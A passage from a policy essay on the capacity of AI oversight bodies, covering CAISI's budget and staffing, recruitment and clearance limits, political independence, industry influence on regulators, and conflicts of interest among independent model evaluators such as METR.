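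A better method is to list an agency's tasks and estimate their cost. The think tank IFP did this for CAISI in May 2026, using interviews with evaluation organisations and staffing levels at comparable bodies. It estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and up to $84 million for everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it. CAISI had about $15 million at the time, including part of a temporary loan. IFP was arguing for a larger budget, so its estimates may be too high, but it published its assumptions.

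IFP assumed that each employee would cost about $350,000 in salary and overheads, and added smaller sums for contracts and computing. On those assumptions, $84 million would pay for roughly 185 people and $10 million for about 22. The New York Fed had about 22 people working on each of its largest banks in 2014. If CAISI divided 22 people equally among five developers, each developer would get four or five, and some of those would be managers or support staff. With so few people, CAISI could test one model thoroughly but would struggle if two developers released new models in the same month.

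Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of what developers and overseers can do, because AI agents now do much of the work. A developer can put thousands of agents on a problem, which an overseer can't do without computing power. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, calls this a "tokenocracy" in *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), because companies charge for model use by the token. IFP's full plan would leave about $5.7 million a year for computing, which may be too little.

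### Pay and recruitment

In August 2026, the AI Security Institute's job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) gave the range for most of the institute's offers as £65,000 to £145,000, plus a pension. The institute adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil-service pay, and at the top of the scale the allowance is nearly half of the total. IFP based its estimate on a federal salary of $195,200, which is broadly similar to the British maximum, and said CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than the normal federal limit.

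Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop reported that he wants them to come for "tours of duty". Short stints would bring in people with recent experience, which matters in a field that changes every few months. But these experts would take their knowledge of particular companies with them when they left.

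Citizenship and security clearance rules also limit whom these bodies can hire and what their staff can see. CAISI requires US citizenship, according to NIST, while AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. But British security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence, and the highest level usually requires ten. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that this requirement can keep foreign experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. A newly arrived researcher might therefore test a model's hacking skills without being allowed to see intelligence about real attackers.

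The EU AI Office had trouble filling senior posts. It recruited researchers from Google and the UK institute, but for some time after it opened it had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The UK institute brought experienced people from companies into government, but when public bodies hire the same few specialists from each other, as the EU office did from the UK institute, the total number in government doesn't grow.

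### Independence from politicians

An overseer can also lose its independence to the government it belongs to. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November the head of NIST was also running the center. CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

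In October, a news report described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Closer ties to the White House could give CAISI's tests more influence, because officials near the decision are more likely to be heard. But if the center publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has softened its findings. Publishing the results that don't help attackers would make those ties much less worrying.

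### How companies influence the people who oversee them

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, based on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten pointed to influence over academics, nine to the way companies managed information, and seven each to the companies' status and to the media.

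The study is useful as a list of channels to watch. It can't show how strong each one is, because it counts how many experts mentioned each channel, and one that many experts mention may still have little effect. The sample was small, and nobody checked the experts' beliefs about companies' influence against actual decisions. The study also predates the laws in California and New York, so it covers a period when companies were mostly trying to shape rules rather than comply with them.

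Companies can also deliberately cause what Vermeule calls epistemic capture. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Von Knebel warns that a company may overwhelm officials with complex material or show them only the evidence that suits it. Understaffing makes such capture more likely because overworked officials have less time to look for missing evidence.

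Regulators can bring in expertise from outside, but each way of doing so creates a conflict of interest.

| Source of expertise | What the regulator gains | The conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Secondments, in which government and companies lend each other staff | People with current practical experience | They may favour an employer they expect to return to |
| Advisory panels | Advice from several disciplines, quickly and cheaply | Industry members may outnumber the rest |
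| Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision with relaxed rules | Direct experience of new technology | Companies that take part may get better treatment |
| Public consultations | Evidence from anyone affected by a rule | Companies can afford the most detailed submissions |
| Research partnerships | Long-term work with companies and universities | The regulator may come to depend on its partners' money or equipment |

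The evidence on secondments and job changes is mixed. Von Knebel cites research suggesting that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which gives officials a reason to become competent and strict. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more favourable to industry in their last year in office. Both findings could be true, since an official who spent years building a reputation for toughness could still favour a company in a single decision.

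A government can undermine an advisory panel from the start by picking the wrong members. The EU's expert group on AI guidelines had only four ethicists among its 52 members. It removed proposed "red lines" for autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens, and critics accused it of helping to delay effective regulation. Von Knebel describes two remedies for consultations. Canada's energy regulator pays individuals and non-profit groups to prepare evidence, and two Peruvian regulators publish their reasons for accepting or rejecting each comment. Paying a university group to answer a developer's submission on a technical AI rule would cost little compared with the $10 million that CAISI already receives.

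A secondment helps the regulator for longer if the visitor also trains the permanent staff. Von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise can increase an agency's dependence if the agency learns nothing from it. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, CAISI is recruiting through guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits as well as ordinary federal hiring. Its permanent staff will therefore need to learn from the visitors before they leave.

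### Who pays and chooses independent evaluators

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR doesn't take money from frontier developers. But when METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they worked unpaid and without all the relevant files, using $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, according to Frazier's account in Broadband Breakfast. The credits for this one investigation equal 4 percent of CAISI's yearly budget. An evaluator that can't do its work without a developer's credits and permission is only partly independent, even if it refuses the developer's money.

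Evaluators also have personal ties to AI companies. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and CAISI and has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR, and that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. People in the field reply that it has always been small and that developers' former employees are well suited to judging models. They're probably right, but evaluators should at least keep staff from working on evaluations of companies they have ties to.

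Other evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, and she has backed laws on the subject, but it describes the same incentive that led Gujarat's auditors to report false readings. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the situation with the credit-rating market before 2008, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

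She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A fund would stop a developer from cutting off an evaluator's income after an unfavorable report, but the developer could still refuse to invite that evaluator back. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in 2026 asking developers to use several evaluation groups, give them the same access as in-house safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. METR had much less editorial control than that at Anthropic.

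California passed two laws on evaluators in 2026, before deciding how thorough an evaluation must be. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers of the most powerful models should have to accept evaluators inside the company, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

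A registry could help officials find evaluators and discover conflicts of interest, if evaluators had to declare their clients and funding. It wouldn't stop a developer from picking the most lenient evaluator listed. Compulsory audits also have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. That is a reason to check the quality of audits, which Siegel-Singh would do by having evaluators share their results with one another.

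### Knowing how to build a model and knowing how to question its builders

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and no government is likely to hire many of them. But an overseer mostly needs to be able to judge whether the evidence supports a developer's claims. A good statistician could have spotted the weak survey in Anthropic's February risk report without having trained a model.

The AI Security Institute makes a similar distinction in its advertisement for a programme manager, who doesn't have to be a machine-learning researcher but must understand the researchers' work well enough to challenge it and to judge which experiments are difficult or speculative. *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (Howell, 2024) adds that regulators must understand how companies operate, because decisions under deep uncertainty depend on judgement that people acquire through experience. An expert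 in reinforcement learning may not notice, for example, that a safety team reports to the manager responsible for the release date.

In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes propose that agencies employ AI engineers to work alongside their lawyers. Both work for an AI company and mainly want to remove rules that obstruct AI, but the arrangement would suit a stricter regulator equally well. A lawyer can identify what a company has promised in its safety framework, and an engineer can say which records would show whether it kept the promise.

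Some oversight work does require people who have built models. A model's test score depends on the software around it, and IFP notes that testers have to experiment to find the setup that brings out its full ability. Someone without experience building models might report that a model can't do something when the test was set up badly. People who have trained models are also more likely to know which experiments a developer would normally run, and so to ask for results missing from its report. A few such people in each team could be enough, as long as they had the time and computing power to run their own tests.
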